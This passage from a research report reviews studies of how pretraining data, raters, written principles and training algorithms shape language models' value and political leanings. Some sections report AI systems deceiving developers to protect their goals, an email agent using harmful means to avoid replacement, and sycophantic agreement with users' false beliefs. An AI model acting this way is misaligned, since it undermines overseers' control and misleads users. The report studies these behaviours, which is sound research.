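Cognitive biases are only an analogy for values. Anchoring has a clear neutral point, because an irrelevant number should not change the answer, but a choice between freedom and family duty has no such point. A bias can also reflect poor reasoning, as when a model accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds plausible. Developers write instruction data mainly to teach tasks, so it might not remove anchoring even if data written for that purpose could. Itzhak and colleagues also varied supervised fine-tuning data,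 not preference judgements. Their result makes it more plausible that leanings survive later training, but it doesn't measure how strongly values persist.

### Changing only the earlier text

Comparing Llama with Gemma, or OLMo with T5, can't show that pretraining text causes a lean, because the models also differ in vocabulary and design. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design and changing only the text about AI.

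Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they added documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to protect its own goals. The model trained only on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. On questions from sources that the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

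All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates of misaligned choices were 34% and 9%. The difference in pretraining text therefore still had a large effect after training on more preference pairs than any of Christian and colleagues' runs used.

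An initial lean does not always persist through later training. Another model, trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI, started at 51% but ended below the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that extra examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They ran each condition only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance, and they studied safe behaviour, not contested values such as family duty.

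The starting model can also influence what a model learns from new data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed preferences for certain cheeses to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. Both copies then went through identical fine-tuning on conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

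The fine-tuning conversations were equally consistent with both values, and the earlier documents influenced which one the model learned. Preference labels could be ambiguous in the same way. If raters choose an answer that recommends staying near a parent, the label doesn't record whether they valued duty, affection or caution. Even if new raters made exactly the choices a developer hoped for, two starting models might generalise from them differently.

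### What the results mean for the two claims

These experiments weaken the idea that new raters would be enough to remove a tilt. They don't weaken the broader claim that a tilt comes from a model's inputs, because that claim counts pretraining text as an input. The work of Tice and colleagues directly supports this broader claim.

The results also count against the idea that preference training pushes models towards the same values whatever its inputs. Under the same algorithm, the reward model from Llama moved towards communion and the one from Gemma moved towards agency, and on the standard datasets they ended with different leanings. If preference training always favoured freedom, both should have moved towards freedom.

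A defender of the structural claim could argue that both models were moving towards a balance set by the algorithm, and that training stopped before they reached it. The data could equally have set that balance. Reversing the labels would help show which did, but none of these studies tried it.

The distributional version of the structural claim is easier to defend. A large beta preserves the starting model's leanings, and a method that protects the model's ability to generate text may do the same, so outlooks that were rare after pretraining would tend to stay rare.

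### Would more or better-aimed data remove the rest?

Supporters of the input claim can reply that the preference data were too few or too general. The Llama and Gemma results partly support this reply, because the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew. How closely the data match the value being tested may matter even more than their quantity. With Bhatia and colleagues' small set of opposed answers, DPO moved Llama's stance on abortion a long way in either direction, although their labels were unanimous and real raters disagree. Tice and colleagues' later training matched its test poorly, since its safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. The 34% that remained may therefore be weak evidence of what better-chosen examples could do.

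Li and colleagues tested the effect of quantity by increasing their fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means. With enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions, even without the earlier documents. Models that had seen the documents needed only about a tenth as many such examples for similar results. In at least one case, then, well-aimed data can make up for a worse starting model, but it takes many more examples. The models had nearly reached the best possible score, however, so a harder test might still have found a difference.

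A developer who chooses data to correct a model's lean also has to know which lean to correct. Christian and colleagues followed agency and communion through training and warn that correcting many kinds of value at once may take more data. The correction also may not last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. If that holds for values, a company that fine-tunes a corrected model for its own use could unintentionally restore the original lean.

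Developers can also change the starting model without repeating all of pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added their documents only in a final stage, about 1% of the base model's training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The content of such documents also matters. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) replaced examples of models following certain written principles with general descriptions of models that follow them, and the benefit for those principles shrank in both a GLM and a Gemma model. Developers who want to instill a new tilt may therefore have to supply examples of it even at this early stage.

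## Experiments that change the raters or the written principles

If the input claim is right, copies of one model that learn from different raters or different written principles should end up with different tilts. Researchers have tried both changes, and in several cases something other than the raters' values or the written principles limited the effect.

### Replacing one group of raters with another

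Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings). This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. Every answer had at least two raters, who gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

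Some groups gave different ratings on average. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer higher for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Ali and colleagues describe such figures as percentage differences in the ratings, which makes the groups sound further apart than they are. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 26% of men did.

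The raters' country had no significant effect on any of the five scales. Replacing American raters with German ones would therefore have changed little here, although comparing two rich Western countries is a weak test of whether nationality matters.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings separately. When comparing groups, they used the same number of ratings from each. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and to judge whether each answer was emotionally aware.

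| Raters compared | Measure | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The raters therefore made a difference, as the input claim predicts, but a small one. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' made about five more answers in every hundred emotionally aware. The effect may be small partly because people within each group often disagreed, so a rater's politics or gender only weakly predicts how they will judge an answer. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement within the groups on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44.

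Conservative and Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Generous ratings may separate good answers from bad ones less clearly, which would provide a weaker training signal. The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. If it scores emotional awareness more as liberal raters do, the model trained on their ratings will score higher even if every group is equally happy with its own model. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but Ali and colleagues did not ask each group to rate the model trained on its ratings.

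A much smaller exploratory test compared raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The experimenters took about 600 preference pairs from each country, all from everyday, non-political conversations. They used DPO to train four copies of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, then asked each copy 2,556 survey questions on subjects such as religion and environmental policy. No copy was reliably better at matching public opinion in its own raters' country. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that this lean came from the starting model. The raters' clearest effect was on style, as the American copy used more colons and the British copy used more question marks.

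This result is weak evidence against the input claim. The model was tiny, and 600 pairs is far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed to shrink an inherited gap between reward models. The experimenters had also removed the conversations in which Chilean and American raters were most likely to choose differently. At most, the test suggests that training a model on raters' judgements about small talk does little to give it their country's opinions on religion or the environment.

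### Rating formats, disagreement and algorithms

Ali and colleagues also varied technical choices while keeping the same pool of raters. The table shows how much each version reduced toxicity compared with the model before this training.

| Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| DPO, all ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| DPO, all ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| DPO, two-point scale | −0.198 |
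| DPO, average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| DPO, majority vote for each answer | −0.158 |
| DPO, one rater for each answer | −0.146 |
| DPO, only answers with full consensus | −0.039 |
| DPO, toxicity and emotional awareness together | −0.159 |
| GRPO, toxicity and emotional awareness together | −0.020 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement works about 53% better than majority voting, but the datasets they compare differ in size. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings of toxicity, while the majority, average and single-rater versions have one label for each of the 1,761 answers. The paper doesn't give the size of the full-consensus version, but if raters disagreed about 85% of answers, only about 260 can have remained. Its weak result may only reflect a shortage of data. The two-point scale also lost data, because it excluded neutral ratings.

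Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both start from the same number of answers. Averaging cut toxicity by 0.229 and voting by 0.158. An average can keep some of a minority's objection, while a majority vote discards it, as a median can. The comparison is still flawed, because DPO needs pairs of answers with different labels and the two rules may have produced different numbers of usable pairs.

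With datasets of the same size, DPO's effect on toxicity was about eight times as large as GRPO's. However, the GRPO runs may barely have changed the models. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, GRPO changed each model's accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points. DPO on the same two sets of ratings changed the accuracy of six of the seven models by 0.5 to 2.2 points and left the other unchanged. GRPO also needs a reward for every new answer a model writes. Ali and colleagues explain how they converted participants' ratings into rewards, but not how they scored answers that no participant had seen.

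The technical choices look far more important than the raters partly because the figures for rater groups compare two trained models, while those for technical choices compare a trained model with its starting point. If both sets of figures compare two trained models, moving from a two-point to a five-point scale makes a difference of 0.044, close to the 0.035 between male and female raters. Averaging instead of voting makes a difference of 0.071, and using DPO instead of GRPO makes a difference of 0.139.

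Large technical effects on toxicity would not demonstrate a structural tilt between contested values. Hardly anyone wants a more toxic assistant, so the figures measure how far each method moved a model in a direction most raters wanted. Training on ratings of emotional awareness alone cut toxicity by about 0.15, which suggests that ratings on both scales partly reflected raters' general sense of a decent answer. An algorithm would show a structural tilt if, for example, it produced liberal raters' preferred answers even when trained on conservatives' ratings. Ali and colleagues compared the groups only under DPO, so their results cannot show whether GRPO would have favoured one group over another.

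The difference between averaging ratings and voting matters for the distributional version of the structural claim, because a rule that discards minority ratings can change the finished model even when the raters stay the same.

### Raters can choose only from what they see

A new group of raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much this limits training in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They described values along two dimensions that political scientists had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

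The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. Three answers were hand-picked, with one at each end of a value dimension and one in between, and the fourth was a Llama model's default. Preferences varied widely within every country. They clustered around the balanced answers, but many people favoured each combination of values.

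Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular, self-expressive side of both dimensions, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' scores. This content tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

Developers usually produce candidate responses by sampling one model several times or by sampling several models. On average, only 15% of sets of four such responses contained a traditional one, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. A rater who always preferred the traditional answer could therefore choose it in only about 15% of comparisons, and hiring more such raters would not raise that share. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help either.

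Zhang and colleagues replaced human raters with GPT-4o and made its choices completely one-sided. In one set of runs it always picked the more traditional answer, and in another the more secular one. Two other sets did the same for survival and self-expression values. The prompts came from PRISM, which Bhatia and colleagues also used. Zhang's team trained two Llama models with SFT, DPO and GRPO, and also tried putting examples of preferred answers in the prompt.

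With ordinary candidate responses, models fine-tuned by any of the methods beat their original versions on the chosen value only about as often as chance would predict, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", a technique they call negatively correlated sampling. This raised the share of candidate sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Models trained on these candidates beat their original versions about 70 to 90% of the time.

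An experiment that used only ordinary candidate responses would have shown almost no change in the tilt, even with three training algorithms and raters whose values were entirely new. The structural claim predicts this result, but here the choice of candidates caused it. When the candidates varied, the same algorithms moved models towards tradition, secular reason, security or self-expression, depending on the labels. This is hard to reconcile with a content tilt built into DPO or GRPO.

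These runs show what a model can learn from very consistent labels, but human raters are less consistent. GPT-4o also judged the finished models, so any quirk in how it judged traditional values affected both the training and the test. A win shows that the new answer was more traditional than the old one, but not how far the model moved.

The candidate responses in Ali and colleagues' experiment varied more than usual because one model without safety training generated them under five different instructions. Under some, it answered as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy, and under others it focused on empathy or equality. Raters therefore had real differences to judge, though the Republican answers were the model's imitation and not written by Republicans.

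### A shared taste for agreement

Replacing raters also changes little if the new raters have the same tastes as the old ones. One such taste may be for familiar text. Another is for sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's view even when it is wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes this worse. They divide the possible answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. In the ideal trained model,

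odds of agreeing = reference model's odds of agreeing × M(agree) / M(correct)

where M is the average of exp(r/beta) over each kind of answer, weighted by how often the reference model gives it. Agreement increases only if M is larger for the answers that agree. (Shapira and colleagues use the inverse of beta, so in their paper a larger value means stronger optimisation.)

Suppose the reference model endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer endorsement to correction by 52.5% to 47.5%. If the reward depends only on whether an answer endorses the belief, the reward gap between endorsing and correcting it is 0.1. The trained model then endorses the belief 22% of the time with a beta of 1, and 40% of the time with a beta of 0.1. If raters preferred correction by the same margin, training with a beta of 0.1 would cut endorsement to 8%. The algorithm amplifies whichever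 preference the raters have. It has no effect on a model that never endorses the belief, because it multiplies the existing probability of endorsement, which is zero.

The raters' preference has to hold on average in log-odds, which gives lopsided votes extra weight. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers each get 55% of the vote against a correction and the tenth gets only 5%, agreement wins most of the match-ups. But the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores correction higher on average. With a large beta, training would then reduce agreement.

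Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreeing with users or correcting them. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports the view that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the rewards rather than creating it.

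It is less certain why raters would reward agreement, but Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may find an agreeable answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's mistaken belief, in which case most replacement raters would probably do the same. Or the rater may share the belief. The second cause should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as Anthropic's raters did in 2022. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that separating these jobs would reduce sycophancy, but did not test this.

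They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. The penalty equals beta · ln( M(agree)/M(correct) ) when this is positive and zero otherwise. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the penalty is also 0.1, and endorsement stays at 20%. The raters and the optimisation algorithm can stay the same, but the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer endorses a view only by what it leaves out.

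Sycophancy differs from a lean towards freedom or family duty because it depends on what the user seems to want. A sycophantic model might recommend a job abroad to someone who sounds eager to go, but advise staying home if the person sounds reluctant to leave. Value tests with neutral wording would not detect this, and if the questions hint at an opinion, researchers could mistake sycophancy for a fixed lean.

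*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that asking raters which answer is better reduces a complicated judgement to one choice, in which agreement with the user looks like quality, so no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. The paper calls this a structural feature of training on positive preferences. Its argument is about the form of the question put to raters, which this report counts as an input. The conclusion is also too strong, since Shapira and colleagues found that the reward models favoured correction on most of the prompts tested. More data of the same kind may well repeat the bias where it exists, but developers could ask raters to check facts before choosing.

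Preference judgements may not be the main source of sycophancy. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models with their finished assistant versions in five families. It measured how often a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly but switched to a wrong answer after a misleading cue. The cues included a user's remark such as "I think the answer is (C)", irrelevant facts, and a fake earlier answer from the model. In four families, the pretrained model switched at most 4% as often as the assistant. In the fifth, Qwen, the pretrained model switched more often than the assistant.

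Gupta and colleagues could test OLMo 2 at the stages in between. Of the questions the model could answer without a cue, it gave in to the cue on 5.3% after pretraining and 57.7% after SFT. The largest increase therefore came before DPO, when the model was imitating example answers. Huang and Cai similarly found that OLMo 3's tendency to give in rose sharply before preference training began.

If this pattern is general, changing only the preference raters would come too late to remove most of the tendency. The tendency would still come from an input, the example answers, and some of those may come from models that had already learned to please raters. The evidence covers only one line of OLMo 2 models and single-letter answers without reasoning. Most of the cues were unrelated to a user's opinion, so Gupta and colleagues measured something broader than sycophancy.

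### Truthfulness and political lean

Raters can also share a standard that most people would defend, such as truthfulness, that may still carry a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on datasets that distinguish true statements from false ones, then had them score pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same political topic. The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher, although the training data mostly concerned ordinary facts. Reward models that other developers had trained on standard human preferences leaned the same way, and larger models leaned further.

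The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. This counts against the idea that the training algorithm generally favours the left, since a general bias should affect every topic in the same direction.

The reward models' left lean has several possible explanations. On climate, left-leaning statements may fit the scientific evidence better, so a reward model that has learned to prefer truth would favour them. On other topics, left-leaning statements may only sound more like the true sentences in the training data, for example because they use more cautious or academic language. The lean could also come from the starting model, as preferences about agency and communion did in reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Finally, a language model wrote the political statements and may have given the left-leaning ones better arguments.

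If the lean comes from facts, a panel split evenly between left and right would still reproduce it as long as both halves marked true statements as true. Removing it would mean rewarding some false statements. If the lean comes from style or from the starting model, a developer could reduce it without losing accuracy, by using true and false statements with matching styles or by choosing another starting model. The political balance of the raters would not be the main thing to change in any of these cases.

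### Rewriting the principles

Replacing written principles should be easier than replacing raters, and Anthropic has tested this with principles from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants proposed statements on an online platform and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. They trained a comparison model in the same way on principles Anthropic had written.

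About half the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias in a test covering nine characteristics, such as age, religion and disability. On contentious prompts, it was more likely than the comparison model to recast the issue in positive terms instead of refusing. The two models did about equally well in mathematics, language understanding, helpfulness and harmlessness.

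Their political leanings, however, were similar. The way the researchers chose principles offers a simpler explanation for this than the training method does. They kept only statements that found support across the main groups of opinion, which excluded divisive ones such as a statement that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The public constitution therefore gave little guidance on the conflicts in which a political tilt would show. The two models also shared a starting point, and any lean in it could have survived in both.

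This way of choosing principles has its own tilt, toward those that people agree on. A different public would supply different principles, but the rule would still drop the ones its members disagreed on.

OpenAI's project had a wider geographical scope but tested less. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers to contested prompts, then compared their views with its Model Spec. Participants' views mostly agreed with the document. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. Because the project only compared a text with public opinion, it could not show whether a model trained on the revised text would lean differently. Participants also judged model-written answers, so the limits that Zhang and colleagues found in candidate responses may apply.

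The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing contested principles directly. Telling GPT-4o to pick the more traditional answer, then training a model on its picks, amounts to training on a one-line constitution. Four such instructions, in two opposed pairs, moved the models in four different directions when the candidate answers varied. Written principles can therefore change a model's tilt a great deal if they take a side, though a company that aims for neutrality will usually avoid writing them that way.

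### Whose judgement fills the gaps

Most constitutions contain several principles, which can conflict or fail to cover a case. Whoever labels the training data then has discretion over which answer is better, much as a judge does when the law does not settle a case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) draws this comparison and measures the discretion in safety datasets. It finds that human raters often have to decide which principle takes priority, and that models trained on their choices develop priorities of their own. Two developers could therefore adopt the same constitution and train models with different values.

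Different models also apply the same written principles differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), researchers asked leading models from three developers whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The three models' judgments agreed only moderately. Developers who used different models to label training data would therefore get somewhat different data, even with the same Spec.

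Models make mistakes, so disagreement alone does not prove that the judges' values decide the cases the written principles leave open. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o had a short instruction and only two answers to compare, yet it differed from human labels on 14% of pairs for traditional against secular values and 22% for survival against self-expression. If such errors are random, they make the labels less reliable without pushing them in one direction. If a judge's values were influencing the labels, its choices on the open cases would lean the same way as its own answers. This influence is plausible because the reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different leanings after training on identical judgements.

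Even a modest lean in the judge could have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a constitution settles 70% of comparisons between freedom and family duty, splitting them evenly, and the judge decides the other 30%, picking freedom four times out of five. Freedom then wins 59% of all comparisons. If the reward model learns this as a general preference, then with a beta of 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, the trained model would favor freedom in 97% of its answers. A new constitution that was just as even-handed and left the same cases open would produce the same result, but a different judge might not.

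## Comparisons of models released by different developers

Few outsiders can retrain a commercial model, but anyone can compare released models. Developers in China, the United States and Europe use similar algorithms, while their raters and rules differ more. For example, China's government requires models made there to embed socialist values, as Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. If models from different countries lean in different directions, the cause is probably their data, raters or guidelines. If they all lean the same way, the cause could be the algorithms or overlapping training text.

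### Seven models before and after post-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares the base and finished chat versions of seven open models, each from a different developer (four Chinese, two American and one French). The base versions have only gone through pretraining.

Bladon and Bent's test uses 79 short scenarios about a conflict between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down. They filled in 28 pairs of countries and asked the models, in English, French and Chinese, which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They put countries in both roles and both positions. For the main results, they kept the 31 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced opposite answers, as they should if a model has a real preference.

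Each model's score is its log-odds of siding with China, where 0 is neutral. The table gives the English results for the four Chinese models. For the last column, the chat model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing.

| Model (developer) | Base | Chat | Chat, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
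| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral, while its chat model favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Llama, Gemma and Mistral all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. If moving against China counts as moving towards a Western developer's side, six of the seven models moved towards their own developer's side, and Yi was the exception.

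Leaving out GLM, whose base model behaved unlike the others, the base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15, and their chat versions between −2.77 and +2.91. This fits poorly with the claim that training algorithms favour the same content everywhere, because an algorithm that pulled all models towards one set of values should have brought them closer together.

The algorithm may still have affected the size of the shift. In the ideal formula with a beta of 0.1, a 58% majority for China would produce a reward gap of 0.31, which is enough for Qwen's shift of 3.06. A modest lean in the data could therefore have been enough, though nobody outside Alibaba knows whether the shift came from preference training.

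### How firm the result is

Seven models is a very small sample. If each model had been equally likely to move in either direction relative to its maker, at least six of the seven would have moved in the same direction 12.5% of the time. A second test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives a p-value of 0.032.

The phrase "maker's direction" is also imprecise, because for Western models it means a move against China rather than towards their own country. The chat version of Mistral, the French model, leaned against France by 1.46 when the researchers asked in English. It favoured France, by 0.45, only when they asked in French.

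Qwen is the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. After written reasoning, the other three all leaned against China, and GLM did so strongly. Qwen's lean towards China also shrank, and its final choices were almost evenly divided between China and the other country. But other results suggested a real preference. Qwen still favoured China by 1.37 when told to answer as neutrally as possible. When the countries were invented, it rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, so the lean did not depend on facts about real countries.

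The base models' neutrality is less certain. A base model may not tend to answer such questions, so a forced choice between A and B could miss a lean it has. Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.04%, so the test provides almost no evidence about its preferences. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have made an existing lean measurable rather than created it. They consider this less likely for Qwen, whose base model nearly always answered A or B.

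The paper's title claims more than its design can support. Post-training introduces example answers, preference judgements, written guidelines and new algorithms together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Raters' judgements are also data, and models now write much of the rest of the training data. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell which component matters, or whether any developer intended the shift. For example, a developer might have changed the model's view of China by accident while training it to be helpful.

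Models with public checkpoints can be compared at each training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a lean towards harmless options in OLMo's 32-billion-parameter Think and Instruct lines. The lean rose sharply at DPO in the Instruct line but stayed near the base model's level throughout the Think line. The Instruct line's DPO used preference pairs of assistant replies in conversation, while the Think line's used pairs of reasoning on problems. DPO alone therefore does not produce this lean, and the preference data are the likelier cause, although the two lines also differed in their SFT data.

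### Leans that base models already have

In economics, at least part of the lean seems to come earlier. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested whether models could predict the results of published studies, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. They selected cases where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. The study's finding matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of these cases and the market one in 371.

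Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the interventionist expectation was right than when it was wrong. Two base models from Alibaba already had this gap, and it grew with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The gap rose from 11.5 to 16.4 percentage points for Qwen 3 14B and from 9.9 to 20.3 for Qwen 3 8B.

This gap could arise without an ideological tilt, because about 58% of the findings favoured the interventionist side. A model that picked that side 58% of the time, whatever the question, would be right on 58% of the interventionist cases and 42% of the market ones, a gap of 16 points. Lee and colleagues raise the related concern that journals may publish some kinds of result more readily than others.

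Their second measure also gives a different result for the base models. It is the share of a model's errors that lean towards intervention minus the share that lean towards the market. With instruction tuning, this difference rose from −2.0 to +9.6 points for the 14B model and from +1.9 to +16.9 for the 8B model. By this measure, both base models were nearly neutral and most of the lean appeared in post-training, much as Bladon and Bent found for China.

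*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), a larger study, found the lean in base models on geopolitics as well. The researchers had models classify sentences whose wording already settled the answer, for example whether a government's plan was credible, and swapped different names into them. Sixteen models from the United States, China, Canada and France tended to judge Western countries more favourably than poorer ones, and left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones. Base models showed the same pattern, and instruction tuning did not reverse it. The researchers report that tuning reduced the bias, but they give the same two averages, 0.432 and 0.346, for another quantity, so the size of the reduction is doubtful.

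In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) got usable answers from base models by showing a model a Swiss politician's answers to 60 political questions and having it predict the next answer. They repeated this for 192 elected politicians and compared the average prediction with the real average. Most effects of post-training were small or moderate, but some were large.

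One of the largest differences concerned whether it is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time. About 30% of the politicians agreed. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B assigned an average probability of 51% to agreement, and the chat version 3%. In the 8B model, the figure fell from 48% to 1%. These drops could equally reflect a content tilt against traditional families or a distributional tilt, in which the chat models predicted the majority's answer for nearly everyone. Post-training does not always have this effect, since the largest chat model, 405B, was only about two points from the politicians' actual rate of agreement.

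*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances in open datasets with those of the models trained on them and found a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. Pretraining data contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically slanted material as post-training data. A correlation across only eight issues can't show which training stage caused a stance, but it fits the claim that the tilt comes from data, raters and guidelines better than the claim that it comes from the algorithm.

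### Why countries and economic policy might differ

Differences in subject may explain part of the disagreement. Economists have written extensively about minimum wages and health insurance, and a base model learns which results they usually report. Bladon and Bent's incidents are invented, with the roles balanced so that neither country is usually at fault, so pretraining provides less guidance on how to judge them. A developer may also have legal or commercial reasons to train its model on how to talk about its own country. Few developers have a comparable reason to train a model on the effects of trade policy.

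Opposing texts may also cancel out, so a base model trained on both could look neutral on average and still contain both points of view. Post-training might then make one of them more prominent. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models assessed the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question, and that the order of the languages was much the same in all three.

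But the subject matter can't be the whole explanation, since Elbouanani and colleagues found a geopolitical lean in base models. They asked models to label a sentence, which a base model can do from its associations with a country's name, whereas Bladon and Bent asked for a verdict. Associations with wealth or stability may affect the labels more than the verdicts.

### Leans that models share across borders

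*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) and *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions* (Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with opinion polls. For a long time, studies of this kind tested almost only American models, so they could not show whether a Western lean was specific to American developers.

Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire on moral values and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned this way slightly less, but the difference between Chinese and American models was a tenth of the size of the overall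 lean. On the moral questionnaire, the two groups of models showed no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only a little.

The models' lean toward American answers came mostly from a few topics. Compared with Chinese participants, models and Americans gave more weight to preventing harm, were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and were less accepting of corporal punishment. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones. The moral questionnaire is the weaker of the two measures, because even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants. But the models leaned much further toward Americans than that average did.

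Other recent work also finds that models share values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the value profiles of models of different origins clustered at the edge of the human range and were closer together than those of people within any one country. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one country to another. Their refusals had a geopolitical bias in the same direction whether the developer was American or Chinese. This conflicts with the pattern Bladon and Bent found in smaller, older models.

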